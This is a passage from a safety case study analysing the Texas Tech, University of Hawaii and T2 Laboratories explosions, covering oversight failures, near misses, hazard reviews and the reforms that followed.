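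Dominick Casadonte, the department chair at the time of the accident, said in a talk later that year that inspections had been consistent until about 2003, when objections from faculty, staff and graduate students made them sporadic (*Chemical Safety at Texas Tech*, Casadonte 2010). The department last held mandatory safety training for researchers in 2006, and then left training to individual professors. It also had a chemical safety committee, made up mostly of professors without tenure, but the committee never met. Casadonte (2016), in *Changing A Culture*, says that members used it to fill their quota of committee work.

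Giving the inspectors authority to stop work would have helped with the violations they could see, but it might not have prevented the students from making 10 grams. The university's chemical hygiene plan, its main set of laboratory safety rules, required written procedures and prior approval for chemicals that damage health, such as carcinogens, but not for explosives. A separate procedure for explosives covered training and records of use. An inspector who happened to arrive while the students were making the large batch would therefore have had no written limit to compare it with. As at UCLA, the inspections concentrated on general conditions, while the most dangerous decision was about quantity.

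The extent of the safety office's authority is also uncertain. Young wrote in July 2010 that the office could close a laboratory if it found an immediate risk to "life or limb". Either the rule had changed since the accident, or the office already had this power but its staff did not think they could use it.

After the accident, Casadonte gave all 25 faculty members five business days to clean up their laboratories and bring their stores of flammable solvent within the limits, or face three days' suspension without pay. Every PI complied, according to a safety review by ALERT (2010). The explosion had probably made them more willing, so the threat may not fully explain their compliance.

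### What the funder had asked for

Homeland Security funded Northeastern University, which hired Texas Tech as a subcontractor in October 2008. Their agreements required committees to approve experiments on people, animals or recombinant DNA, but not experiments on explosives, which were the subject of the project. A general condition made the university responsible for researchers' safety.

Matthew Clark, who directed Homeland Security's university programmes, told Kemsley that the department had always required researchers to follow university rules and federal regulations, but had never asked them to prove that they did. He said the accident left him "a combination of hurt and furious".

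The CSB called this a missed opportunity, because a university that wants funding has to meet the funder's conditions. Texas Tech had already accepted responsibility for safety in general terms, so another general promise would probably have changed nothing. But a requirement to send written procedures to outside experts might have forced someone to write down the 100-milligram limit, and the experts could have asked how the students would keep to it.

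Homeland Security added something close to that in 2011. Universities funded through its research centres had to identify the hazards of their work, have faculty oversee student researchers and get independent experts to review their safety procedures. The centres had to pass these conditions on to subcontractors such as Texas Tech.

### Stop-work orders and new limits

After the explosion, all the ALERT universities voluntarily stopped their laboratory work with explosives until independent experts had audited their procedures. The stoppage lasted about four months at Texas Tech and up to ten months at the other universities, which had no part in the accident. It was a much stronger response than the safety office had ever been able to impose.

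Three of the experts visited Texas Tech on 25 May 2010. They read the procedures, toured the laboratories and asked a student to explain how he prepared an explosive. Students said ALERT's first safety course was much too long and contained so much irrelevant material that they lost interest. The experts agreed to prepare training on the work the students actually did.

They limited each batch to 500 milligrams, based on the Navy's guidelines. Weeks thought this was too much, and he and Hope-Weeks chose a limit of 50 milligrams for their own laboratories. Chemists elsewhere gave Kemsley other figures, so there was no single correct limit that the students should have known from their general training.

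| Group or laboratory | Amount in one batch |
|---|---|
| Wight's group at Utah, sensitive explosives | 10 mg limit |
| Texas Tech groups, after the accident | 50 mg limit |
| Texas Tech groups, before the accident | 100 mg limit, spoken |
| Texas Tech students' own understanding | 200–300 mg |
| Los Alamos, as a former chemist recalled | 500 mg limit |
| ALERT programme, after the accident | 500 mg limit |
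| The batch that exploded | About 10,000 mg |

The two Texas Tech groups drew up new rules within days. Their *Modified Safety procedures as of 1-18-10 for the Hope-Weeks/ Weeks Labs* (2010) required a PI and the student to sign a written procedure before any work began, and the safety office to review it. Students had to date their notebooks and record the quantities they used. Hope-Weeks would spot-check the notebooks at weekly meetings, where someone would take minutes.

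One of these rules still relied heavily on the student's judgement. A "minor" departure from a procedure needed only a note in the notebook, while a "major" one needed a new procedure, and the rules did not define either word. The students in 2010 might well have called their scale-up minor. The 50-milligram limit removed the need for that judgement about quantities, but not about other changes.

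### A new reporting line for the safety office

Texas Tech moved the safety office from the finance side of the university to the vice president for research, who could influence professors through research funds and policy. It also hired two more chemical safety officers in 2011. Texas Tech University's *Snapshot of Actions subsequent to January 2010 energetics incident* (2011) reports no known violations in random checks of the explosives laboratories as of that August. But the university had two more laboratory accidents that October, one of them five days before the CSB published its case study.

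The new reporting line did not settle who would stop unsafe work. Four years after the explosion, Texas Tech University's *Report on Laboratory Safety* (2014), an internal audit, found that the chemical hygiene officer had the authority to remove people from laboratories but believed this was a job for PIs or departmental safety officers. Safety staff also thought that a department or college should decide whether to lock a professor out. The auditors warned that a laboratory could keep operating unsafely while people worked out whose decision it was.

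They also found laboratories that the safety office had not inspected for more than 18 months. The office scheduled visits by how long each laboratory had waited, without considering how dangerous its work was, so a group that made explosives could wait as long as one that mostly used salt water. The university later enforced its rules more firmly, and by 2016 Casadonte had reported that it changed the locks on laboratories with serious violations.

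### How the Board closed its recommendations

The CSB made four recommendations, two of them to Texas Tech. It asked the university to extend its chemical hygiene plan to physical dangers such as explosions and to check that people followed it. It also asked for a system for reporting accidents and near misses, with one person responsible for getting the problems fixed.

In May 2012 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board judged the university's plans acceptable but left both recommendations open until the work was finished. The vice president who had been dealing with the Board then left Texas Tech. The 2014 audit found that nobody had contacted the Board since, because the remaining staff did not know whose job it was.

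The U.S. Chemical Safety Board closed both recommendations as acceptable on 1 June 2015. Its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* cites the revised safety plan and the accompanying training as reasons for accepting the plan. This is weaker evidence than the original recommendation called for, because a university can revise its rules and train people in them without checking what happens at the bench. The evidence for the reporting system was more concrete. The Board described an online form, introduced in 2014, that allowed anonymous reports of near misses and unsafe practices. A new assistant vice president was responsible for ensuring that the university acted on the reports.

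The third recommendation led to the American Chemical Society's guide to evaluating hazards. Besides its five methods, the guide gives examples of changes that may need a new evaluation and discusses why researchers fail to recognise them. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board closed the recommendation in August 2015, rating the work as exceeding what it had asked for. The remaining recommendation asked OSHA to publish a bulletin about physical hazards. In 2013 OSHA cited the Texas Tech case in its advisory laboratory guidance.

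Casadonte also described a later accident at Texas Tech, in which a small vial exploded during a different kind of experiment. The student was working in a hood and wearing goggles, a lab coat and gloves, and needed treatment only for cuts to the hands. The PI and the safety office could immediately read the student's electronic notebook, and they identified the chemicals from it. In 2010 the two students had named different compounds, and Hope-Weeks could never be completely certain which one had exploded.

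## University of Hawaii, 2016: small changes that led to an explosion

On 16 March 2016, Thea Ekins-Coward, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Hawaii at Mānoa, pressed a button to turn off the pressure gauge on a steel tank. The tank, which held hydrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide, exploded. She lost her right arm above the elbow, and the blast burned her face and damaged her hearing.

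In Hawaii the danger grew over several months through a series of changes that each had a sensible purpose, unlike at Texas Tech, where the students had made one very large batch. Ekins-Coward met her PI, Jian Yu, every week while they made the changes.

The university hired the University of California's Center for Laboratory Safety to investigate. *Report to the University of Hawaii at Manoa on the Hydrogen/Oxygen Explosion* (Merlic, Ngai and colleagues, 2016) reconstructs the accident in one volume and makes recommendations in another. The investigators could not interview Ekins-Coward. Her account comes mainly from her later lawsuit and from what she told the Honolulu Fire Department, whose report a pseudonymous chemistry blogger quoted at length in *More details on the UH-Manoa incident* (Chemjobber, 2016). The CSB did not investigate because it had too few staff, according to *University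 of Hawaii lab explosion/Credibility of Investigation* (Palmer, 2016).

### From separate gas lines to one tank

Yu's laboratory grew bacteria that make a biodegradable plastic. Microbiologists call them knallgas bacteria, after the German word for an explosive mixture of hydrogen and oxygen, because they get their energy by combining those two gases. They also need carbon dioxide as a source of carbon.

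From 2013, the laboratory fed the bacteria gas from three separate cylinders. Each gas passed through its own flow meter, and the three mixed in a small device just before reaching the bacteria. Any unused gas escaped into a fume hood. The mixture was explosive, but the supply line held little of it at any moment.

This wasted a lot of gas, so Yu asked Ekins-Coward to develop a closed system when she arrived in October 2015. His original proposal still had two gas lines, one for oxygen and one for hydrogen and carbon dioxide. After she arrived, they decided to mix all three gases in advance in a single 50-litre tank, which would keep the supply uniform throughout an experiment. They chose the tank's size by calculating how much gas a dense culture would use in three days. Merlic and colleagues found no written analysis of the risks.

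The laboratory was already mixing the same three gases in advance in a 3.8-litre pressure vessel to feed bacteria in petri dishes, and Yu had used that vessel to train Ekins-Coward. The vessel had worked for about eight months without trouble, so the tank may have looked like a bigger version of familiar equipment.

The tank was an inexpensive model from an industrial supplier, made for storing compressed air. Its instructions said to fill it only with dry air and warned against flammable gases. Its digital pressure gauge was not "intrinsically safe", meaning that nobody had certified it as unable to ignite a flammable gas. Yu's 2013 paper on the older system had named an intrinsically safe gauge. In February 2016 the researchers fitted a similar digital gauge to the small vessel because it measured the bacteria's gas consumption more accurately than the old dial.

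A portable tank also undid the precaution of keeping the laboratory's hydrogen and oxygen cylinders about 6 metres apart. Ekins-Coward would fill the tank with hydrogen and carbon dioxide on one side of the room, then carry it to the other side and add the oxygen.

The last change was to the gas mixture. The bacteria ran out of oxygen first, so she gradually gave them more of it and less hydrogen.

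None of these changes was necessary for growing the bacteria. On the day of the explosion, another postdoc in the same room was feeding a second bioreactor from separate cylinders.

### Eleven fills

Ekins-Coward's notebooks record eleven fills of the tank between 1 February and 16 March. The table shows eight of them. The pressures are gauge readings in pounds per square inch (psi), which exclude atmospheric pressure (14.7 psi). The percentages are raw instrument readings and do not add up to exactly 100.

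| Fill | Experiment dates | Pressure (psi) | Hydrogen | Oxygen | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–3 February | 37.4 | 66.3% | 26.7% | 10% |
| 2 | 8–12 February | 69.0 | 66.9% | 19.8% | 12.2% |
| 3 | 22 February–4 March | 68.1 | 72.5% | 21.3% | 13.9% |
| 5 | 22 February–4 March | 90.4 | 61.5% | 32.3% | 6.2% |
| 8 | 7–11 March | 99.4 | 62.3% | 26.7% | 10.4% |
| 9 | 14–16 March | 59.7 | 68.4% | 20.6% | 11.8% |
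| 10 | 14–16 March | 79.7 | 55.2% | 38.3% | 6.7% |
| 11 | 14–16 March | 117.3 | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

The tank was rated for 140 psi. According to Merlic and colleagues, the researchers assumed the process was safe because they stayed well below that pressure. Even the last fill reached only 84% of the rating.

But the rating describes how much pressure the tank can safely hold, not whether its contents will explode. Hydrogen can burn in oxygen at concentrations of up to 95%, and all eleven mixtures were in the explosive range. Igniting such a mixture can multiply its pressure by as much as 20. The last fill could have reached more than 2,000 psi, in a tank that should have withstood about 500.

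The researchers seem to have watched only the pressure limit, which gave them no reason to avoid adding oxygen. An optimiser given the same task and limit could have made the same choice.

Yu may not have known how far the fills had drifted from the original plan. He told fire investigators that the tank's normal operating pressure was 50 psi and that it held 70% hydrogen, 20% oxygen and 10% carbon dioxide. But ten of the eleven fills were above 50 psi, and the tenth fill had nearly twice as much oxygen as he described. He may instead have been giving the original plan from memory, two weeks or less after a traumatic accident.

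### How much energy the tank held

A rough calculation shows the combined effect of these changes by comparing the small vessel, holding the standard 70:20:10 mixture at 30 psi, with the tank's tenth fill, the last one that Ekins-Coward analysed.

The amount of gas in a container is n = PV/RT, where P is the absolute pressure (the gauge reading plus 14.7 psi), V is the volume, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature, taken here as 21 °C. Two molecules of hydrogen burn with one of oxygen, and the reaction stops when either gas runs out. Burning one mole of hydrogen releases about 242 kilojoules if the water it forms stays as vapour.

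| | Small vessel | Tank, tenth fill |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 3.8 litres | 50 litres |
| Absolute pressure | 44.7 psi (308 kPa) | 94.4 psi (651 kPa) |
| Total gas | 0.48 mol | 13.3 mol |
| Hydrogen | 0.34 mol | 7.3 mol |
| Oxygen | 0.10 mol | 5.1 mol |
| Hydrogen that can burn | 0.19 mol | 7.3 mol |
| Heat released | 46 kJ | 1,770 kJ |

The tank therefore held about 1.8 megajoules, 38 times as much as the small vessel. This ratio is the product of three changes. The tank was 13.2 times as large, and its absolute pressure was 2.1 times as high. The remaining factor, about 1.4, comes from the extra oxygen given to the bacteria, which made each litre of gas more energetic even though it contained less hydrogen. In the standard mixture, the oxygen runs out when only 40 of the 70 parts of hydrogen have burned. The tenth fill had enough oxygen to burn all 55 parts of its hydrogen.

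The calculation assumes ideal gases, complete burning and the stated composition throughout each container. It gives the heat released, only part of which goes into a blast. Small changes to the inputs make little difference. For example, Ekins-Coward remembered filling the small vessel to 27 psi, which would give 43 kilojoules.

Nobody measured the mixture that exploded. If it had the same composition as the tenth fill, it held about 2.5 megajoules, roughly the energy of 600 grams of TNT. Merlic and colleagues made the same assumption about composition but estimated only 70.5 grams. Their figure looks too low for two reasons. They used 9.09 moles of hydrogen, which is what the tank would hold if 117.3 psi were the absolute pressure. Adding atmospheric pressure raises the amount to 10.2 moles. They also counted each gram of hydrogen as about 3.9 grams of TNT, which is close to the value for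 a gram of mixed hydrogen and oxygen. A gram of hydrogen burned with plenty of oxygen releases as much heat as nearly 29 grams of TNT.

### Questions before a weekly meeting

Before accepting Ekins-Coward, Yu asked her in writing about her safety responsibilities in earlier jobs. She replied that she made sure risk assessments were complete before starting work, as she had learned to do in Britain. Merlic and colleagues praised Yu for asking, which they considered good and uncommon practice.

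She emailed notes to Yu before their weekly meetings. Her notes for 21 October 2015, three weeks after she started, included most of the questions that a hazard evaluation would have covered. She suggested combining the hydrogen and carbon dioxide and adding the oxygen separately. She pointed out that several papers recommended keeping oxygen below a limit of between 4% and 6.9% to avoid an explosion. If the laboratory used more than that on a small scale, she asked, "are they safe to scale up?" She also asked whether she needed a flameproof coat, whether the laboratory had any standard operating procedures, and whether she should write her own risk assessments.

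Merlic and colleagues found no answers to these questions, and no further safety concerns in her later meeting notes or notebooks. Yu may have answered in conversation, but Thea and Amy Ekins-Coward's lawsuit (*Complaint*, 2017) alleges that he did not, and that he had also refused Thea's request on 7 October for training on compressed gas cylinders. No trial tested these allegations.

By that time Ekins-Coward had finished the university's general courses on laboratory safety, biological safety and hazardous waste, unlike Sangji at UCLA, who had missed the general training altogether. But general courses could not have taught Ekins-Coward whether this particular mixture was safe in a 50-litre tank.

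Every fill the laboratory analysed had at least 19.8% oxygen, almost three times the highest limit she had quoted. She could have raised the question again, since she had a doctorate in chemical engineering and had read the relevant papers. But she was new, and the laboratory had worked with these bacteria since 2008. If Yu showed her a premixed vessel and nothing happened, she could reasonably have taken that as his answer.

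The weekly meetings continued through all eleven fills. They dealt with improving the growth of the bacteria, much as the meetings at Texas Tech had dealt with results. In interviews with the fire department, Yu and Ekins-Coward each said the other had designed the tank. Whoever designed it, Yu knew that it existed and what it was for, and nobody outside the laboratory had reviewed the design.

### A technician, an inspector and two funders

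When Ekins-Coward tested the tank with the building's air supply, it leaked. She took it to a technician in the university's School of Ocean and Earth Science and Technology, who replaced some badly cracked seals and noticed rust falling out. He knew hydrogen tanks have special requirements, but he assumed this one was for air. He later told the investigators he would have refused to work on it if he had known about the hydrogen.

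He was probably in the best position of anyone outside the laboratory to stop the project. He had the right knowledge and had the tank in his hands, but nobody told him what would go into it. The researchers never labelled the tank with its contents. If they had labelled it "hydrogen and oxygen", he would have known what it was for, even if nobody had recognised that this was important.

The safety office inspected the laboratory in January 2016, when the tank was already in the room, and noted only documentation problems. The inspector's checklist covered chemical storage, waste, fume hoods and training records. It had two questions about storing gas cylinders and none about using them. The laboratory passed partly because its hydrogen and oxygen cylinders were the right distance apart, according to a news article reprinted in UCLA's *Craig Merlic leads UCCLS safety investigation at University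 of Hawai’i (UH)*.

Merlic and colleagues think a conversation with the researchers might have revealed that they were storing the gases together. The January inspection came before the tank's first recorded fill on 1 February, so the inspector would have had to ask what the tank was going to be used for. But the researchers were already using the same mixture in the small vessel. Researchers said inspectors sometimes visited laboratories when nobody was there to ask.

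Low staffing made such conversations less likely. The university had more than 300 PIs and 500 laboratory rooms, but only two members of its safety office directly supported research and provided safety training. The office already reported to the vice chancellor for research, an arrangement close to the one Texas Tech adopted after its explosion. Merlic and colleagues called this structure excellent, but it did not give the inspector a reason to ask about the tank.

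The U.S. Office of Naval Research and Bio-on, a European company, funded Yu's work. Neither asked for a risk analysis. The Navy office required a safety survey before funding work with explosives, but its definition of explosives covered hydrogen and oxygen as liquids, not as gases.

### Electric shocks, then a small explosion

Some weeks before the accident, Ekins-Coward told Yu that she was getting electric shocks when she touched the tank and the small vessel. She told the fire department that he said not to worry about it. Yu and the other postdoc told the university's investigators that Yu had recommended wearing gloves at all times to prevent static, but that people did not wear them regularly.

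These shocks were a direct warning. A person can barely feel a discharge of 1 millijoule, and hydrogen in air needs only 0.02 millijoules to ignite. Any shock she could feel therefore had at least 50 times the energy needed for ignition. Hydrogen needs even less energy to ignite in pure oxygen.

Gloves are near the bottom of the hierarchy of controls. Grounding the tank, so that any charge drained away, would have been more reliable, but it would have taken some thought. The paint on an identical tank insulated so well that investigators had to scrape one leg down to bare metal before they could attach a ground wire.

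On 15 March, the day before the accident, Ekins-Coward filled the small vessel and pressed the button to turn off its gauge. She heard a crack from inside, and the pressure immediately dropped. When she opened the vessel, she smelled burning and found the petri dishes cracked and singed. The gas had ignited without rupturing the vessel. Merlic and colleagues suggest that the gases were poorly mixed, so they burned without detonating.

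She was alarmed and told both Yu and the other postdoc. Yu strongly advised her not to use the vessel again. That took the vessel out of service, but the 50-litre tank stayed in use with the same gases, a gauge from the same manufacturer and no connection to ground. The next day she filled the tank to 117.3 psi, its highest pressure yet, and pressed the same kind of button.

Even the advice about the small vessel was not followed for long. Investigators later found the vessel in its incubator, at 60.5 psi and containing bacterial cultures. They did not say who had refilled it.

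Merlic and colleagues conclude that the three researchers dismissed the small explosion as an anomaly, although all of them knew that mixtures of hydrogen and oxygen were hazardous. They attribute this to familiarity, citing research that people see a danger as smaller if they have chosen it, feel in control of it and have lived with it. This is plausible, but they could not ask Ekins-Coward what she thought. There may have been more ordinary reasons, such as that an experiment begun on 14 March was still running and stopping would have ruined it. The researchers may also have been reassured that the vessel survived the small explosion, although that explosion involved only about a fortieth of the energy in the tank's previous fill.

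The people at Texas Tech had about three years to learn from their near misses, while those in Hawaii had one day. That is too short for a committee to meet or a safety office to write a report. The only response fast enough would have been a rule to stop all work with the mixture after an unexpected ignition until someone could explain it.

### Two explanations of the spark

The fire department finished its investigation two weeks after the explosion. It concluded that pressing the "off" button had made a spark inside the gauge, which was not intrinsically safe, and that the spark had ignited the gas. It relied mainly on Ekins-Coward's account of pressing the button on both days.

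Merlic and colleagues agreed that the gas had ignited at the gauge but disputed that the electronics had caused the ignition. They commissioned a laboratory in New Mexico to test the gauge found on the small vessel and an identical new tank and gauge. Pressing the buttons produced no stray current. The thin steel disc that separated the tank's gas from its gauge was still airtight after the explosion, so the gas had probably never reached the circuits.

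An engineer then charged himself to 4,000 volts and pressed the button. Nothing happened until he also touched the gauge's metal housing. The investigators concluded that static electricity had passed between Ekins-Coward and the tank when she steadied the gauge with her hand, causing a discharge in its stem.

The static explanation fits the tests and the earlier shocks better, but it isn't certain. The air in the Hawaii laboratory was typically at 65% humidity, which makes it hard for static to build up, while the test laboratory was at 27%. When the investigators shuffled across a rug at the university, they could not produce a noticeable charge. They also reached the scene 13 days late, after cleaners and engineers had moved much of the debris, and part of the gauge was missing. Merlic told a reporter that the university had placed no restrictions on the team, but according to the team's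 report, the university's lawyers did not authorise cutting open the damaged parts. The investigators conceded that they could not rule out a fault in the gauge.

A laboratory that accepts the fire department's explanation might buy a better gauge and continue as before. According to Merlic and colleagues, that would not have prevented this explosion. Even if the electronics had been at fault, an intrinsically safe gauge might not have been enough, because such gauges are certified only for use in no more than 21% oxygen at about atmospheric pressure. The tenth fill had 38% oxygen at more than six times atmospheric pressure.

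The investigators listed other things that could have ignited the mixture, including gas rushing through a partly open valve and static on the plastic bag Ekins-Coward used for samples. They thought an explosion was "bound to occur" with so many possible sources of ignition. Mixing the gases only as the bacteria needed them, as the other postdoc was doing, would have removed most of the fuel.

### The fines and the lawsuit

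Hawaii's workplace safety agency cited the university for 15 violations and proposed a fine of $115,500. Chemistry World reported that the violations included failing to reduce the risk of explosion, failing to make sure that people followed safety practices, and having an inadequate chemical hygiene plan. In October 2016 the two sides settled on nine violations and $69,300, a reduction the Honolulu Star-Advertiser attributed to the university's prompt action after the blast. The fine per violation stayed at $7,700, and the total fell because the agreement combined similar violations. The explosion did about $716,000 of damage to the building alone, roughly ten times the final fine.

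Ekins-Coward sued in January 2017. The university's invitation had stated that she was not an employee and would not receive an employee's benefits. But its lawyers responded to the suit by arguing that she could claim only workers' compensation, which is for employees and limits how much they can recover (Civil Beat's *Can a Woman Who Lost Her Arm in a Lab Explosion Sue* (2018)). Her lawyers eventually won a ruling that she was not an employee, and in November 2024 the university filed an agreement to drop its appeal in that dispute (Hawaii Intermediate Court of Appeals' *Thea Ekins-Coward vs. University of Hawaii* (2024)).

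The university also blamed her for choosing unsafe equipment. Her lawyers say in Stewarts' *UK national who sustained upper limb amputation following workplace injury in Hawaii* that they showed the university had approved it. She settled for £5 million (about $6.7 million), nearly 100 times the final fine, but the university denied liability. As in the UCLA prosecution, no trial decided how responsible the PI was.

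### Reviewing changes and stopping work

On the day of the accident, the university shut every laboratory that used flammable or pressurised gases. They were still closed more than three months later, according to the Associated Press' *Static electricity caused Hawaii lab explosion* (2016). Merlic and colleagues recommended the same kind of response to a near miss involving a highly hazardous material. Work should stop immediately, if necessary in every laboratory doing something similar, and anyone who saw the near miss, including an undergraduate, should be able to call for the stop. The laboratory would then report the near miss to the safety office or a committee, without fear of punishment.

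They also wanted inspectors to visit while people were working and to ask how they used hazardous materials, as well as checking how they stored them. Laboratories would have less time to fix serious problems, and inspectors would return to see whether they had fixed them.

By the time the investigators reported, the university had set up a faculty-led safety committee that would have to approve experiments with explosive gases. The investigators thought the accident would probably not have happened if other members of Yu's institute had reviewed the plan. The technician's reaction supports this, because he had no connection with the research and would have refused if he had known one fact about the tank's contents.

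Merlic and colleagues recommended a form of management of change, in which researchers would describe any planned change to a hazardous procedure in writing and a committee that included experts would review it. The changes they listed were increases in scale, changes in physical properties such as temperature or pressure, new equipment and new personnel. This process would have covered the tank and both gauges.

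It might not have covered the oxygen. The list does not mention the composition of a mixture, which Ekins-Coward adjusted from one fill to the next as part of the experiment. A committee could hardly have met before each adjustment, but it could have set a maximum oxygen concentration when it approved the original procedure and let her change the mixture freely below that. The limit she had found in the papers would have ruled out every mixture she analysed.

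## T2 Laboratories, 2007: a runaway reaction in an industrial plant

At 1:33 pm on 19 December 2007, a chemical reactor burst at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, and its contents exploded. The blast killed four people who worked there, including one of the two owners. It injured 32 others, 28 of them members of the public at surrounding businesses. It was equivalent to about 1,400 pounds (640 kilograms) of TNT, roughly a thousand times the energy in the Hawaii tank.

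Despite its name, T2 Laboratories was a production plant. It made a petrol additive called MCMT, and the batch that exploded was its 175th. But the process came directly from laboratory bench trials, and the owners who ran those trials went on to supervise the plant. Unlike the safety officers at Texas Tech, who never felt they had the authority to stop work, the owners could stop production whenever they liked, but they did not know about the hazard.

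The main account is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009). The board's *T2 Laboratories Explosion and Fire* (2009), a transcript of the public meeting where the investigators presented their findings, adds some details. The investigators had to infer parts of the story because the fire destroyed the records of later batches and the two people in the control room died.

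### How a reaction runs away

Some reactions give off heat, and heat makes most reactions go faster. A cooling system can keep such a reaction steady as long as it removes heat as fast as the reaction produces it. In a runaway reaction, the cooling falls behind, so the mixture warms up, the reaction speeds up and produces still more heat, and the cooling falls further behind. The heat output grows roughly exponentially with temperature, while the heat escaping through the vessel wall grows only in proportion to the temperature difference across it, so cooling that was ample at first can be inadequate a few minutes later. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, says the greater danger is often the pressure buildup, which can burst the vessel.

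A runaway can also heat the mixture enough to start an unintended second reaction. At T2, the first step in making MCMT was to heat sodium metal with an organic liquid in a solvent called diglyme. The sodium reacted with the organic liquid, producing hydrogen and heat. At a slightly higher temperature, the sodium also reacted with the diglyme, releasing far more energy.

| Temperature | What happened in the first step |
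|---|---|
| 99 °C | The sodium had melted and the operator started the mixer |
| 149 °C | The operator turned off the heating, and the reaction kept warming itself |
| 182 °C | The operator started the cooling |
| 193 °C | The highest temperature in T2's bench trials |
| 199 °C | The second reaction began, in the CSB's tests |
| About 260 °C | Temperature and pressure shot up, in the CSB's tests |

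### From one litre to 2,450 gallons

T2 began by blending solvents. In 1998 the president of a fuel additive distributor asked T2's owners, a chemist and a chemical engineer, to consider making MCMT. Neither owner had worked with reactive chemical processes, and they took two years to agree. The distributor's president, who had a doctorate in chemistry and more than 20 years' experience, gave them old patents and helped with the research.

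In 2000 and 2001, the chemist ran about 110 trial batches in a one-litre glass reactor to establish the chemistry and find the best yield. He told the CSB that he never saw extreme heating. The reactor needed no cooling, and sometimes he had to warm it.

These results were reassuring partly because the trials never went above 193 °C, about 6 °C below the temperature at which the second reaction starts. The small glass reactor also lost heat easily. The production reactor held 2,450 gallons (about 9,300 litres). Scaling the glass reactor up to that volume without changing its shape would make it 21 times as wide and tall, so each litre would have only 1/21 as much wall to lose heat through. T2 went from one size to the other without a pilot plant in between.

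The chemist was studying yield, and his 110 trials gave him a good idea of it. Software with the same goal and the same temperature range would have revealed no more about the danger. *A Brief Introduction to Chemical Reaction Optimization* notes that optimisation algorithms can suggest reactions at unsafe temperatures or concentrations, so with a wider range the software might have run into the second reaction by accident.

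One of T2's design consultants recognised that the plant needed a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through a plant asking what would happen if each flow, temperature or other quantity were too high, too low, late or absent. The CSB found no evidence that T2 did one. The T2 explosion is now a teaching case. In *Safety Module 1*, Willey, Cutlip and Fogler (2021) ask engineering students to do the missing HAZOP. One row of their HAZOP form covers too little or no cooling water.

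The CSB thinks a thorough HAZOP would probably have led T2 to test the reaction properly. That is plausible, but hazard assessments can miss runaway reactions. The CSB also investigated Morton International, a New Jersey dye manufacturer that assessed the hazards of one process in 1990 and again in 1995. Neither assessment considered a runaway reaction, and in 1998 the process had one that injured nine people.

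### Warnings in the first ten batches

T2 made its first full-size batch on 9 January 2004, and the first step produced unexpected heat. The reactor already had a cooling system, installed only for later steps. T2 changed the recipe, added cooling to the first step and started another batch.

T2 had three near misses in which a batch got too hot. Batch 5 heated out of control, and Batch 10 also got hotter than expected, though less severely. The CSB's report describes Batch 5 as a runaway, but Robert Hall, who led the investigation, told the Board that none of the three had fully run away, because T2 restored the cooling in time.

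The owners carried on, changing the recipe in each of the first ten batches and never repeating one to find out what had caused the heating. On 24 May 2004, after Batch 11, the chemical engineer told investors that the plant had started up successfully. The investors had all pulled out by the end of the year, and T2 then relied on sales to pay for its raw materials. A long pause to investigate would have cut off that income, although the CSB does not say whether this influenced the owners.

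On 28 July 2005, starting with Batch 42, T2 increased its batch size by a third. A runaway could now release more energy, and the reactor's cooling and venting needs had probably changed. No record shows that T2 analysed the new risk, and the same is true of the successive changes to the Hawaii tank. By the end of 2007 demand had grown, and T2 was making three batches a week.

Hall said that the owners "normalized that deviation", meaning that they came to accept the overheating because nothing terrible followed. He compared them to NASA, which kept launching space shuttles with faulty seals until one destroyed the *Challenger*. The comparison is fair, although the owners did try to control the overheating by adding cooling, which had worked. But each successful batch showed only that the cooling had worked that day, not what the mixture would do without it.

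Even a run of 174 batches without an explosion is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If each batch had a 1.7% chance of exploding, a run that long would still happen about one time in twenty. At three batches a week, that risk would mean an explosion about every 20 weeks on average.

### The last ten minutes

On the morning of 19 December, the operator started Batch 175 at about 7:30 and began heating it at about 11:00. The first sign of trouble came shortly after 1 pm. The operator probably turned on the cooling at 182 °C, as the procedure required, but the temperature kept rising.

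The cooling failure would have been hard to recognise immediately because the temperature was supposed to rise until the cooling took effect, so at first the batch looked much like a normal one. The operator had only a 17 °C rise in which to notice the difference before the second reaction began.

At 1:23 he had a colleague telephone the owners to report a cooling problem and ask them to come back to the plant. This escalation followed the plant's usual practice, because employees expected the chemical engineer to be able to control any such problem. When the owners arrived, the chemist went to look for the mechanic and the engineer went to the control room, a small concrete building 50 feet from the reactor. The engineer then went out to the reactor. He told a worker that he thought there would be a fire, waved people away and went back into the control room.

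The emergency vent opened at about 1:33, with a noise that witnesses compared to a jet engine. Less than ten seconds later the reactor burst. The engineer and the operator died in the control room, and two other operators died while leaving the reactor area. The blast also destroyed a trucking company's office trailer 250 feet away, but its employees had gone home early for the holidays.

The people at the plant had few ways to save the batch. By 2007, the written procedure no longer included instructions for a loss of cooling. Under earlier versions, operators were to open the water valve fully and then open a manual bypass, though these steps might not have worked, depending on which part had failed. T2 had a second source of water on site, but the operators would have had to connect it with hoses, and Hall said they did not have time.

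### One water supply and a vent that opened too late

City water entered a jacket around the reactor, boiled and carried the heat away as steam. This cooling system had more than ten times the capacity of the heating, but it could stop working if any one of several parts failed, including the supply valve, the drain valve and the compressed air that moved both. T2 did no preventive maintenance on the system and used its parts until they broke. The drain valve had failed at least once since 2006.

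The CSB never learned which part failed on 19 December. At the public meeting, a man in the audience asked about scale, since Jacksonville's water is hard and T2 had boiled it in the jacket for 175 batches. Hall replied that scale was a possible cause, but the explosion could have knocked any deposits off the metal. Another possibility was a faulty temperature reading, which would have misled both the operator and the automatic cooling program.

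The last protection was a four-inch emergency vent, sealed by a rupture disc, a plate designed to burst at 400 pounds per square inch (psi). The engineer had sized the vent for the hydrogen that a normal batch produces. The CSB calculated that once the second reaction had started, a vent that opened at 400 psi would probably not have saved the reactor, whatever its size.

A disc set at 75 psi probably would have prevented the explosion, even with the same size of vent. It would have burst during the first reaction, while the pressure was still rising slowly. The drop in pressure would have made the liquid boil, carrying off heat and chemicals, so the mixture would never have become hot enough for the second reaction.

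Hall had only second-hand evidence about why T2 chose 400 psi, because the people who had done the work were dead. He understood that they had considered the pressures they wanted for all three steps, which took place in the same vessel. If a later step needed more than 75 psi, a lower setting would have interfered with it, and T2 would have had to change more than the disc. But nobody could make that choice sensibly without knowing about the second reaction.

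### How much time a person needs

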